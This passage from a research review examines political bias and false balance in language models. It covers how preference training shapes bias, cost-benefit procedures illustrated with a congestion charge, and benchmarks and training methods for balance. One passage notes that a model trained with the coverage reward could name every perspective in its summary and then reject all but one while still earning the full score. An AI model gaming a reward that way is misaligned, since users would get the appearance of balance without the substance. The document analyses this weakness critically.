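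Studies of nonpolitical biases also suggest that the content of the preferences matters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias toward harmless options during the training of two versions of OLMo. In the chat version, the bias appeared mainly during DPO, which used preferences between chat replies. DPO had no such effect in the reasoning version, where the preferences were based on the quality of reasoning. Other biases hardly change during DPO. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small OLMo 2 model scored 0.591 on a test of social stereotypes after supervised tuning, 0.599 after DPO and about 0.594 late in the next stage.

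### An experiment that would isolate human feedback

To find out what human feedback adds, researchers should give one base model supervised tuning and then make four copies of it.

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | RLHF with real human preferences |
| C | RLHF with the same pairs of answers, but with the preferred one chosen at random |
| D | RLHF with real human preferences, after removing every political question |

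If B became more one-sided than C, the human choices would be responsible, not just the extra training. If D changed as much as B, the cause would probably be a general preference for confident or tidy answers that carried over to politics. If only B changed, the raters' choices on political questions would more likely be the cause.

The researchers should repeat the experiment with several base models and several values of the penalty weight β, because a weaker penalty is likely to increase the effect of the raters' preferences. They should also vary what the prompt reveals about the user, to test whether RLHF mainly trains the model to predict the user's politics.

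The researchers would then give each copy a survey with both normal and reversed wording to measure its consistency across issues. To measure one-sidedness within an issue, they would ask each copy to assess a policy, then record whether the answer mentions the main drawback. They would also give each copy different reasons to support or oppose it, then ask for separate estimates of the policy's effects.

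Published comparisons of base and tuned models record only which side each model takes. They show that tuned models are more consistent across issues, but not whether tuning makes a model worse at identifying the drawbacks of the side it takes.

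## How can a model be made to weigh costs against benefits when it is used?

Users can get a more balanced assessment from a model without retraining it, mainly by splitting the assessment into parts. The most promising approach is to have the model estimate each cost and benefit separately before it gives a verdict, and then to combine the estimates using weights the user has chosen. The evidence is indirect. Researchers have tested similar procedures, some on policy questions, but nobody appears to have measured whether any procedure keeps a model's verdict from influencing its estimates.

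| Procedure | Closest test | Did it use contested policy questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate each effect in a new conversation | GPT-4 scored local policies on one criterion at a time | Yes, but without comparing scores given before and after a verdict |
| State value weights separately | The same scores, ranked with different criteria | Yes, but only as an illustration |
| Ask for the strongest case on each side | A model answered from one-sided documents | Yes |
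| Ask what would count against the preferred option | Models searched for a hidden number rule | No |
| Have models debate before a judge | Debates on moral and controversial questions | Yes, but they measured the judge's choice of side |

### An example: a congestion charge

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into its center. A model is asked about each effect separately. It estimates benefits of $40 million a year, from shorter journeys and cleaner air, and costs of $30 million a year, from running the scheme and from trips that people give up. The net gain is $10 million a year.

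A supporter who lets the verdict influence the estimates might raise the benefits by 20% and lower the costs by 20%, and an opponent might do the reverse.

| Estimates ($ million a year) | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made before any verdict | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Supporter's | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Opponent's | 32 | 36 | −4 |

If B is the benefits, C the costs and s the shift, the net result is B(1 + s) − C(1 − s), which equals (B − C) + s(B + C). The error is s(B + C), so it grows with the sum of the benefits and costs. Here a 20% shift changes the result by 0.2 × 70, or $14 million, which is more than the net gain of $10 million. An opponent needs a shift of only about 14% (10/70) to turn the gain into a loss.

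Someone who sees only the opponent's −4 can't tell whether it is distorted. The separate estimates show that the benefits have fallen and the costs have risen. A model that overestimated everything by 20% would raise both, for a net gain of 48 − 36 = 12. We would expect belief overkill to move the two estimates in opposite directions repeatedly over several runs.

People can also oppose the charge without disputing any of the estimates. Suppose $12 million of the costs fall on low-income drivers, and someone thinks a dollar lost by these drivers should count twice. The weighted costs are then $18 million + $24 million = $42 million, and the net result is −$2 million. The opponent in the table reaches a similar total by misjudging the facts, whereas this person accepts all the estimates and might support a charge with a discount for low-income drivers.

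A model could report the weight at which the verdict changes instead of giving a verdict. In this example, the charge is worthwhile unless losses to low-income drivers count more than about 1.83 times (22/12) as much as other losses.

### Estimating before the verdict

A user first lists the policy's likely effects. As in the proposed death penalty test, they then ask the model to estimate each effect several times, in new conversations that mention no stance, and combine the estimates only at the end.

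Starting a new conversation is safer than telling a model to ignore what came before. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 texts, such as summaries and answers to factual questions, from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a random low score from an earlier attempt. With these prompts, seven of the eight models gave lower ratings on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rating fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41.

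The earlier score may not account for the whole drop, since the prompt also included the attempt number. But on the task where the researchers tried two remedies, neither warning the model to disregard this information nor having it reason step by step reduced the effect. Deleting the earlier score is simpler and doesn't depend on the model's ability to ignore it.

Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't guarantee that it will reason impartially either. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured which answer models favored when they answered without reasoning first. This initial leaning skewed both the reasoning that the models then wrote and how they used that reasoning to reach an answer.

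The policy's name alone could trigger such a leaning. Where possible, the user should ask about an effect without naming the policy, for example how much time drivers would save if 15% fewer cars entered a city center. Leaving out the name can't correct estimates that a model learned from partisan sources.

Separating the questions should also reduce halo effects, in which a rater's overall impression influences ratings of particular qualities. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly scores answers on one criterion at a time. The benefit probably varies by model. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the halo effect in essay scores was about three times as large for some models as for others, but no model showed a larger effect than the more affected of two human raters. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found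 that two models kept four qualities of a summary about as separate as experts did. Neither study involved policies, on which a model may have a stronger overall opinion.

The closest policy test is in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (Bina, Luong and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 scored 13 local environmental policies, including congestion charges, from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria such as health, access to services and the economy. Each query covered one policy and one criterion. GPT-4 listed weaknesses as well as strengths. For example, its assessment of how a ban on gasoline-powered leaf blowers would help a city adapt to climate change included the point that electric blowers might cost low-income households more.

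The resulting rankings roughly agreed with those based on scores from members of the researchers' own lab, mostly students. That is some evidence that the scores are sensible, but the lab members were not experts and could share GPT-4's biases. The scale is also flawed for weighing costs because it measures how well a policy does on each criterion, so a policy that does harm gets a low score instead of a negative one. For a congestion charge, it would be better to ask for the size of each gain and loss, with losses counted as negative.

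### Choosing the weights

Bina and colleagues' results also show how much a ranking can depend on values when GPT-4's scores stay the same. Replacing city vehicles with electric ones ranked second of the 13 policies when the researchers counted only the two climate criteria, but ninth when they counted only the nine criteria for quality of life. In both rankings, they gave every criterion they counted equal weight.

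The weights should come from the user or the public, and users should commit to them before seeing the estimates. Otherwise, a model that can no longer adjust the facts to suit its verdict might adjust the weights instead. For example, it could double the weight on losses to low-income drivers once the estimates show that doing so would defeat the charge.

One established way to set weights is the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria two at a time. Suppose someone says that shorter journeys matter twice as much as cleaner air, and that cleaner air matters three times as much as convenience. To be consistent, they should also say that shorter journeys matter six times as much as convenience. The method measures how far their answers depart from such consistency. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) has models carry out the whole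 process and reports that this works for various decision problems. But a model's weights can be consistent without matching the values of anyone affected by the decision.

The weights a model states may also differ from the ones it applies. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which concerns healthcare operations, obtains weights both by asking models directly and by inferring them from the models' choices. A calculation outside the model avoids this problem because the user can see which weights it uses.

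### Asking for the strongest case on each side

The simplest procedure is to ask a model for the best arguments for and against a policy before asking for its assessment. This should help if the model can identify the drawbacks but would otherwise leave them out. Models can write both cases, since all six that Pradhan and colleagues tested wrote about equally strong arguments for either position when asked.

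The instruction works less well when the model's material is one-sided. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a system looks up. They added accurate but one-sided documents to the system's collection, then had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 210 contested questions, each in three to five sentences and from five documents. Another model classified each answer as supportive (1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1).

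The table shows the average when the collection contained the most added documents. The instruction told Claude that its documents might be unbalanced and asked it to weigh the strongest evidence on both sides equally. A balanced set had two documents in favor, two against and one neutral.

| What Claude received | Collection tilted in favor | Collection tilted against |
|---|---|---|
| Top five search results | 0.373 | −0.325 |
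| Top five search results and the instruction | 0.256 | −0.291 |
| Balanced documents | 0.153 | 0.038 |
| Balanced documents and the instruction | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The instruction alone removed about a third of the tilt in one direction and a tenth in the other. Giving Claude balanced documents removed much more, and combining them with the instruction worked best. The test limited what the instruction could do because Claude could use only the documents it received. In an ordinary conversation, a model could fill the gaps from what it learned in training.

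As with the advice scores, an average near zero could come from one-sided answers that lean in opposite directions, so these results are weak evidence of how well each answer handled trade-offs.

An answer that presents both sides can still favor one through emphasis. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models included on 28 contested topics, which they put first, and which they developed at length. On all three measures, every model leaned left on economic issues and libertarian on social ones. A user can reduce this problem by requesting the case for each side in a separate conversation, with the same word limit, and reading the two in either order.

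### Asking what would count against the preferred option

People who test a belief often look only for examples that fit it. The psychologist Peter Wason showed this in 1960 by telling people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asking them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and get a "yes", but that answer also fits the actual rule, which is any three increasing numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would also get a "yes" and show that the guess is too narrow.

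In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted this game for language models and tried two prompts that help people. With the first, the model had to propose a triple opposite to its last one in some respect. With the second, it had to find two rules, the hidden one and its complement, so that a triple that got a "no" was an example of the complement. On average, the prompts raised the success rate from 42% to 56%.

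That improvement applies to the models that reason at length before answering. Averaging the published results for the five models that don't gives a success rate of 19% with the ordinary prompt, 25% with the first special prompt and 13% with the second. So the second, more complicated prompt seems to have made these models worse at the task.

Nobody appears to have tested this approach on policy questions. It needs some adaptation, because one cost doesn't refute a policy the way one counterexample refutes a number rule. A model asked what counts against a congestion charge could list several costs and dismiss them all. Asking it what would reverse its verdict is more useful. In the example, the charge stops being worthwhile if the benefits fall below $30 million or the costs rise above $40 million. The model can then look for evidence that either is likely, such as cities where traffic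 returned to its old level after a few years.

### Having models debate

Two models can argue opposite sides of an issue before a judge, who can be a person or a third model. Each debater can strengthen its case by pointing out what the other leaves out, so the judge will probably hear about the drawbacks of both positions.

Debate has helped people judge disputed facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. It went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. People with mainstream views switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9%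 of sessions with the single adviser and 8.6% of debates.

These claims had known answers. A debate might therefore improve an estimate of how much a congestion charge would reduce traffic, but there is no known answer to how much the losses of low-income drivers should matter.

When the question has no accepted answer, the result may depend mostly on the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) staged debates on 145 moral and controversial questions. On a given question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same position about 85% of the time regardless of which models were debating. One side may usually have had better arguments, but when the debaters took turns, the judge also favored the second speaker in most pairings, even though speaking order has nothing to do with the question. Debaters also won more often when they defended the position they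 already held.

Swapping the sides and the speaking order would cancel out some of these effects, but not the judge's leaning. Prasad and Nguyen found that debaters become more confident as they argue, and swapping wouldn't prevent that either.

### Balanced writers, partisan judges

A model that writes balanced answers may still take sides when it judges other answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in three roles on questions that people disagree about, from political controversies to etiquette. As a writer, the model reasoned about the question and then agreed, disagreed or called it debatable. As a judge, it either compared two short answers that took opposite sides or scored each from 0 to 10. In a debate, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy picked the winner. Judges could always declare a tie.

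The models were generally most neutral when writing, especially about political controversies and matters of taste. All five were much less neutral when they compared two answers directly, and they also took sides more often when they judged debates on controversial questions. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The written answer is that it depends on personality, but the comparison of two answers favors the large circle and the debate verdict favors the close friends.

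Some of this change may come from the task, because judges had to consider whether an answer was helpful, relevant, accurate and detailed, and one answer can be better written than another even when the question has no right answer. But the proportion of ties in debates depended mainly on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were debating, which suggests that much of the decisiveness came from the judge.

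The writers' neutrality was also unreliable. In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side. A balanced answer may therefore reflect the options in the prompt as much as the model's position on the question.

For policy questions, it seems better to use a debate to collect arguments than to decide the matter. After the debate about the congestion charge, the judge could list the effects that both sides accept and estimate the disputed ones, without naming a winner. The user would then weigh the effects.

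The findings also matter when LLM judges score other models' answers. If a judge compares an answer that favors the charge with one that opposes it, its verdict may reflect its political preference rather than the quality of the answers. A narrower question, such as whether an answer mentions the cost to low-income drivers, leaves less room for that preference. Scoring the answers one at a time can also help. The judges in this study often gave equal scores when both sides were well argued. But two scores of 8 out of 10 mean only that both answers were good, not that the policy's costs equal its benefits.

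### Should a model make arguments more coherent?

The procedures above are meant to protect separate judgments from coherence pressure, but some researchers want models to increase coherence. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, argues that law and policy contain many inconsistencies that cause unfairness, such as when judges give very different sentences for similar crimes. He thinks that defending such incoherence puts expediency ahead of fairness.

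In his method, a language model extracts the main claims from a text and rates how consistent each related pair is. The ratings become weights from −1 (inconsistent) to 1 (consistent). A separate program then divides the claims into an accepted set and a rejected set. The coherence of a division is minus the sum of the weights of the pairs it splits, so splitting an inconsistent pair raises coherence and splitting a consistent pair lowers it.

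The method can find useful connections. Huntsman applied it to the arguments in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. The method grouped the arguments of the families challenging segregation with a concession by Kansas's lawyer that segregation harmed Black children.

The method can also reject claims that don't conflict with the accepted ones. Huntsman analyzed six claims from the February 2025 meeting between Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The best division put three claims about Russia's broken agreements and the need for guarantees on one side, and three about pursuing diplomacy and a ceasefire on the other. He accepted the first set because it included an established fact, and so rejected the second. The second set included the claim that effective diplomacy requires engaging both countries and that overt hostility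 toward Vladimir Putin would hinder it. But the model had rated that claim as moderately consistent with two of the accepted ones, and a person could easily believe it and still want guarantees.

The congestion charge shows how the method could hide a trade-off. Suppose the claims are that the charge shortens journeys, that it burdens low-income drivers, and that the city should adopt it. A model rates the first and third as consistent (1), the second and third as inconsistent (−1), and the first two as unrelated (0). The most coherent division, with a score of 1, separates the burden on low-income drivers from the other two claims. The program has then reproduced belief overkill, because anyone who accepts the recommendation must deny the burden, and anyone who accepts the burden must deny that journeys get shorter.

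The second rating is the mistake, because a policy can burden some people and still be worth adopting. If the model rates that pair as consistent, the program can accept all three claims. If the user instead requires the program to accept both facts, adopting and rejecting the charge each score 0, so the decision depends on the user's weights.

Coherence is more helpful when the claims are all factual. Suppose a report assumes the charge will cut traffic by 20% when estimating the improvement in air quality, but by only 5% when estimating how much business shops will lose. Both assumptions favor the charge, and they can't both be right. A consistency check would expose this distortion, as long as the user leaves the recommendation out of the list of claims.

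## Can models be trained and tested for balance without false balance?

Developers can train models to treat political opponents alike and to mention more viewpoints, and researchers have tests for both. The main published tests don't directly check whether a model has weighed a policy's costs and benefits correctly, so a model could do well on all of them and still mislead people about the trade-offs.

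"Balance" can refer to any of three targets. Equal treatment means that a model helps people on opposing sides equally well. Coverage means that an answer includes the views reasonable people hold. Correct weighing means that an answer describes each benefit and drawback as about as large as the evidence supports, and makes clear which disagreements are about values.

Suppose someone asks about the congestion charge and gets this answer:

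> Supporters say the charge would shorten journeys, clean the air and leave shops unharmed. Opponents say it would ruin shops, burden low-income drivers and barely reduce traffic. Both sides make good points, and the choice depends on your values.

Each side gets one sentence with three points, and a model could give the same answer to supporters and opponents. But suppose good evidence shows that the charge would cut traffic substantially, cost shops very little and burden low-income drivers. Each side is then wrong about something, and the last sentence presents those errors as a difference in values. This is false balance, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favors one.

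The answer also repeats two cases of belief overkill without correcting either. None of the people it describes thinks that the charge would both shorten journeys and burden low-income drivers. A better answer would accept both effects, say that the charge is unlikely to do shops much harm, and leave the user to decide how much weight to give the drivers' losses.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) mainly tests equal treatment. It uses 1,350 pairs of similar requests from opposing political perspectives, covering 150 topics. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

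Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. For even-handedness, it compared their depth, engagement and evidence. It also checked whether the model refused the request and whether each reply acknowledged the other side, by presenting opposing views or using qualifications such as "however" and "although".

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
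| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Gemini was the most even-handed model but one of the least likely to acknowledge the other side, which is possible because two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed. This isn't necessarily a fault, since many of the prompts ask for a persuasive essay. But it makes the even-handedness score a poor guide to how a model gives advice, and models that argue either side equally well can still favor one side when advising someone.

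The test probably wouldn't catch a reply that mentions the other side only to dismiss it. "Some people worry about shops, although their fears are exaggerated" contains the kind of qualification the grader looks for. If the model dismisses opponents in the same way in both replies, the pair is also even-handed. The score should fall only if the model takes one side's objections more seriously than the other's.

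Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on 85%. The models grade consistently, but they could both make the same mistake. They also sometimes disagree about what counts as balance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

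The comparison between companies is rough because Anthropic ran Claude with its usual system prompt (standing instructions, including one to be balanced on political questions) but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that such differences may affect the results.

Anthropic also trains Claude for balance, using reinforcement learning to reward replies that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another includes the belief that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". These traits should discourage Claude from campaigning, but they might also discourage it from telling a supporter of the congestion charge about a drawback that person overlooked. The published results don't compare Claude with and without this training, so we can't tell how much the training contributes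 to the scores.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the grader scores each answer by itself. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, scores the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. It looks for five faults:

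- dismissing the user's view as illegitimate
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasizing one perspective or omitting others, where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

Of the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models were close to objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on charged ones, especially liberal ones. Uneven coverage was among the three most common faults.

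OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes responses to requests for recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones.

This test is more likely than Anthropic's to catch an answer that mentions the other side but discounts all its arguments, because of its criterion on uneven coverage. Such an answer emphasizes one perspective, so a careful grader should penalize it. But discounting an argument is sometimes correct. If the evidence shows that shops would lose very little, a good answer should reject the claim that the charge would ruin them. The grader has to know the evidence to judge whether the discounting is justified, and the published criteria concern how an answer treats perspectives rather than how large each effect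 is.

The criterion on personal opinions could cause a similar problem. A model might lose points for taking a side if it concludes that a policy's benefits exceed its costs. It can reduce that risk by stating which value judgment the conclusion depends on.

### What OpenAI's revised policy implies

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. When the company published its bias test, it cited the Spec's principle that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganized the document around five values for models: staying faithful to what people intend, avoiding harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency, and taking care over their work and the people it affects.

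Two of these values clearly apply to contested topics. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies this to advice, under which the model should consider how a user might respond to "overlooked consequences" but should not replace the user's judgment with its own.

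For a contested policy, this guidance supports telling users about a drawback they have missed and then leaving the decision to them. That is closer to correct weighing than anything in the bias test. But the guidance is only a statement of intent, and Mowshowitz notes that its values often conflict. He also considers the new Spec similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

### Counting the viewpoints in an answer

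Overton pluralism is the aim of representing all the reasonable viewpoints on a question in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this, OvertonBench, which relies on the people who hold each view.

About 1,200 Americans each answered three questions from a set of 60. For each question, they wrote their opinion, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on whether they agreed with other participants' opinions. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with distinct viewpoints. An answer covers a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. A model's OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints its answers cover, averaged over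 the questions.

For example, 49 participants wanted strict rules on carbon emissions, three wanted rules that also took account of the economy, and eight opposed regulation. OpenAI's o4-mini covered only the largest group and Llama 4 Maverick only the smallest, so each scored 1/3. The researchers also calculate a weighted score that counts people instead of viewpoints, on which o4-mini scored 49/60, or 0.82, and Llama scored 3/60, or 0.05.

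The table shows the unweighted scores that Poole-Dayan and colleagues report. The political questions are about American policy, and the general ones cover subjects such as work, religion and family.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political | 45 general |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.220 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.310 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.398 | 0.289 | 0.432 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.398 | 0.269 | 0.442 |
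| o4-mini | 0.394 | 0.360 | 0.396 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.446 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.385 | 0.262 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.351 | 0.284 | 0.367 |

On political questions, the models covered between about a fifth and a third of the viewpoints. Across all 60 questions, the eight models together covered only 69%. But some viewpoints belong to very few people. In the carbon example, three participants' ratings determined a third of each model's score.

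OvertonBench might detect an answer that discounts the other side, because people who hold a view are likely to notice when a model dismisses it. But they rate only how far the answer represents their perspective, so some may be satisfied with a fair description followed by a dismissal. The benchmark also doesn't test whether their beliefs are true.

Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them on the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and automated results. But each comparison replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven, so the rankings were bound to be similar. Ranking all eight models by their published predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in Gemini's predictions but seventh in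 the human ratings. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, recommends checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge.

DebateQA, a collection of 2,941 debatable questions that Xu and colleagues released in 2024, separately measures how many perspectives an answer covers and whether it tells the reader that the question is disputed. Models were generally good at recognizing a dispute but varied widely in how fully they covered the perspectives. The congestion charge answer at the start of this section would do well on recognizing the dispute.

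### Rewarding a model for covering more viewpoints

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used coverage of perspectives as a training reward. They started with a large set of everyday situations, each with several perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed duplicates and added perspectives where there were too few, so that each situation had at least five.

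The researchers first used supervised tuning to teach small models a fixed answer format, a list of perspectives followed by a summary. Each model then wrote a group of answers to each prompt, and a program calculated each answer's reward in four steps.

1. A similarity model compares every perspective in the answer with every reference perspective.
2. The program pairs two perspectives if each is the other's best match and they are similar enough. It removes each pair before looking for the next, so no reference counts twice. Coverage is the share of references that have a match.
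3. The program groups perspectives in the answer that are nearly the same. Uniqueness is the number of groups divided by the number of perspectives.
4. The program adds up to 1.5 points for coverage, up to 0.3 for uniqueness and up to 0.2 for correct formatting.

Training then makes the answers that scored above their group's average more likely.

Suppose there are five reference perspectives on a congestion charge, and an answer lists four distinct ones, three of which match a reference. If points rise in proportion to each share (the researchers award them in steps), the reward is 1.5 × 3/5 (coverage) + 0.3 × 1 (uniqueness) + 0.2 (formatting) = 1.4. Adding a fifth perspective that matches a new reference raises the reward to 1.7. If the fifth perspective instead repeats an earlier point, uniqueness falls to 4/5 and the answer can also lose the formatting points, which would reduce the reward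 to 1.14.

Answer length levelled off during training with the uniqueness reward but kept growing without it, because the model could raise its coverage by adding more text.

The trained models covered many more of the reference perspectives. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 27.2 out of 100 when the researchers only asked it for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. The improvement was smaller on a version of OvertonBench that used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

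| Model | Reference perspectives: prompted | Reference perspectives: trained | OvertonBench: prompted | OvertonBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | not trained | 0.441 | not trained |

Both trained models beat the much larger GPT-5.4 on questions like those used in training, but not on OvertonBench. Part of their advantage probably comes from learning how the reference perspectives are written. But Qwen3-8B also improved on unfamiliar questions, which is good evidence that training can increase coverage.

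The reward doesn't depend on whether a perspective's factual claims are true or how important they are. The program also calculates coverage from the list of perspectives alone, not from the summary. A summary that named every perspective and then rejected all but one could therefore earn the full reward. This kind of training could make a model better at listing arguments but no better at judging them.

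### Seeking equal approval from both sides

Another proposal is to let people on each side decide whether an answer is acceptable. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval equal. An answer that both sides dislike equally doesn't qualify if another answer would please both more.

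In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers to questions on 20 contested issues, with the questions adapted from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 wrote a case for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Five models also answered in their usual way. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

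| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced answer | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Liberals liked the usual answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did, so readers still see these models as left-leaning, whatever their scores on the developers' tests. Both sides liked Grok's answers almost equally, but each side preferred the balanced answer.

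On average, approval was only slightly lower for the balanced answer than for a one-sided answer that agreed with the reader, though the drop was 26% for conservatives on abortion. The balanced answer still included a paragraph for each side, so Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to readers' disapproval of including the other side at all.

Approval is a poor measure of whether an answer weighs costs and benefits well. When participants judged fairness instead, they rated one-sided answers that agreed with them slightly higher than balanced ones (a difference of 2% or less), so on average people apparently don't find an answer less fair for omitting the other side's case if it favors their own. Ratings for approval, bias, fairness and inclusion were strongly correlated, which suggests that they mostly reflect how much participants liked the answer overall.

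Some readers learned about a drawback. One participant wrote of Gemini's answer on the minimum wage, "It can hurt people as well." Others thought that applying cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem was dehumanizing. Readers can therefore disapprove of an accurate account of trade-offs for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### When the evidence favors one side

Critics worry that balanced answers make weak claims look respectable. A model can do this by giving equal space to both sides of a factual question that the evidence has largely settled. In the approval study, readers rarely disliked the balanced answers, but when they did, they complained of false balance more often than readers of the models' usual answers did.

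Stray and colleagues reply that their definition is for disputes about values. For example, they asked whether people favor carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. They also suggest that seeking approval from opponents should encourage accuracy, because each side will object to errors that favor the other, but they haven't tested this. Anthropic similarly limits the problem by asking Claude to present several perspectives on topics that lack empirical or moral consensus, and to remain factually accurate on every topic.

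These replies work for questions entirely about facts or entirely about values, but most policy questions involve both. Someone's view of a carbon tax depends partly on how much they think it would reduce emissions. Even if reasonable people disagree about the tax, they may not have equally good evidence about emissions.

Overton pluralism has a related weakness. Poole-Dayan and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a large part of the population agrees with it, so a popular mistake can qualify. The weighted score doesn't solve this, because a model scores higher for covering common views whether or not they are well supported. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* argues that coverage must be combined with validity, meaning that people actually support the viewpoints or consider them defensible. This requirement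 would exclude invented viewpoints but would still allow popular errors.

Separating estimates of effects from judgments about how much those effects matter also helps a model avoid false balance. The model can then follow the evidence on each effect and be even-handed only about those judgments.

### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It* that no model can be fully neutral. People disagree about what neutrality requires, and developers' choices of training data and methods introduce some bias. Even choosing which effects of a policy to mention involves a judgment about what matters.

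As their title suggests, they don't conclude that developers should give up. Neutrality can be a matter of degree, and a model gets closer to it by refusing less selectively or describing both sides more fairly. In practice, though, a model may improve on one measure but not on another. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models whose answers seemed more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41), although with so few models this could easily be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on political questions, but an earlier study ranked it the second most slanted model.

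The objection is also weaker against attempts to reduce belief overkill, because a model doesn't have to be neutral to admit the costs of a policy it supports. It can weigh the arguments correctly and still recommend the policy, which it would have reason not to do if it had to treat both sides equally.

### Answers that say too little

A model can also avoid bias by giving answers with almost no content. If it responds to every policy question with "there are strong arguments on both sides", it treats everyone equally but doesn't help them decide. Developers' tests guard against outright refusals, and the approval standard penalizes vague answers if readers dislike them. But a longer answer can be just as unhelpful if it lists many considerations without indicating which are large.

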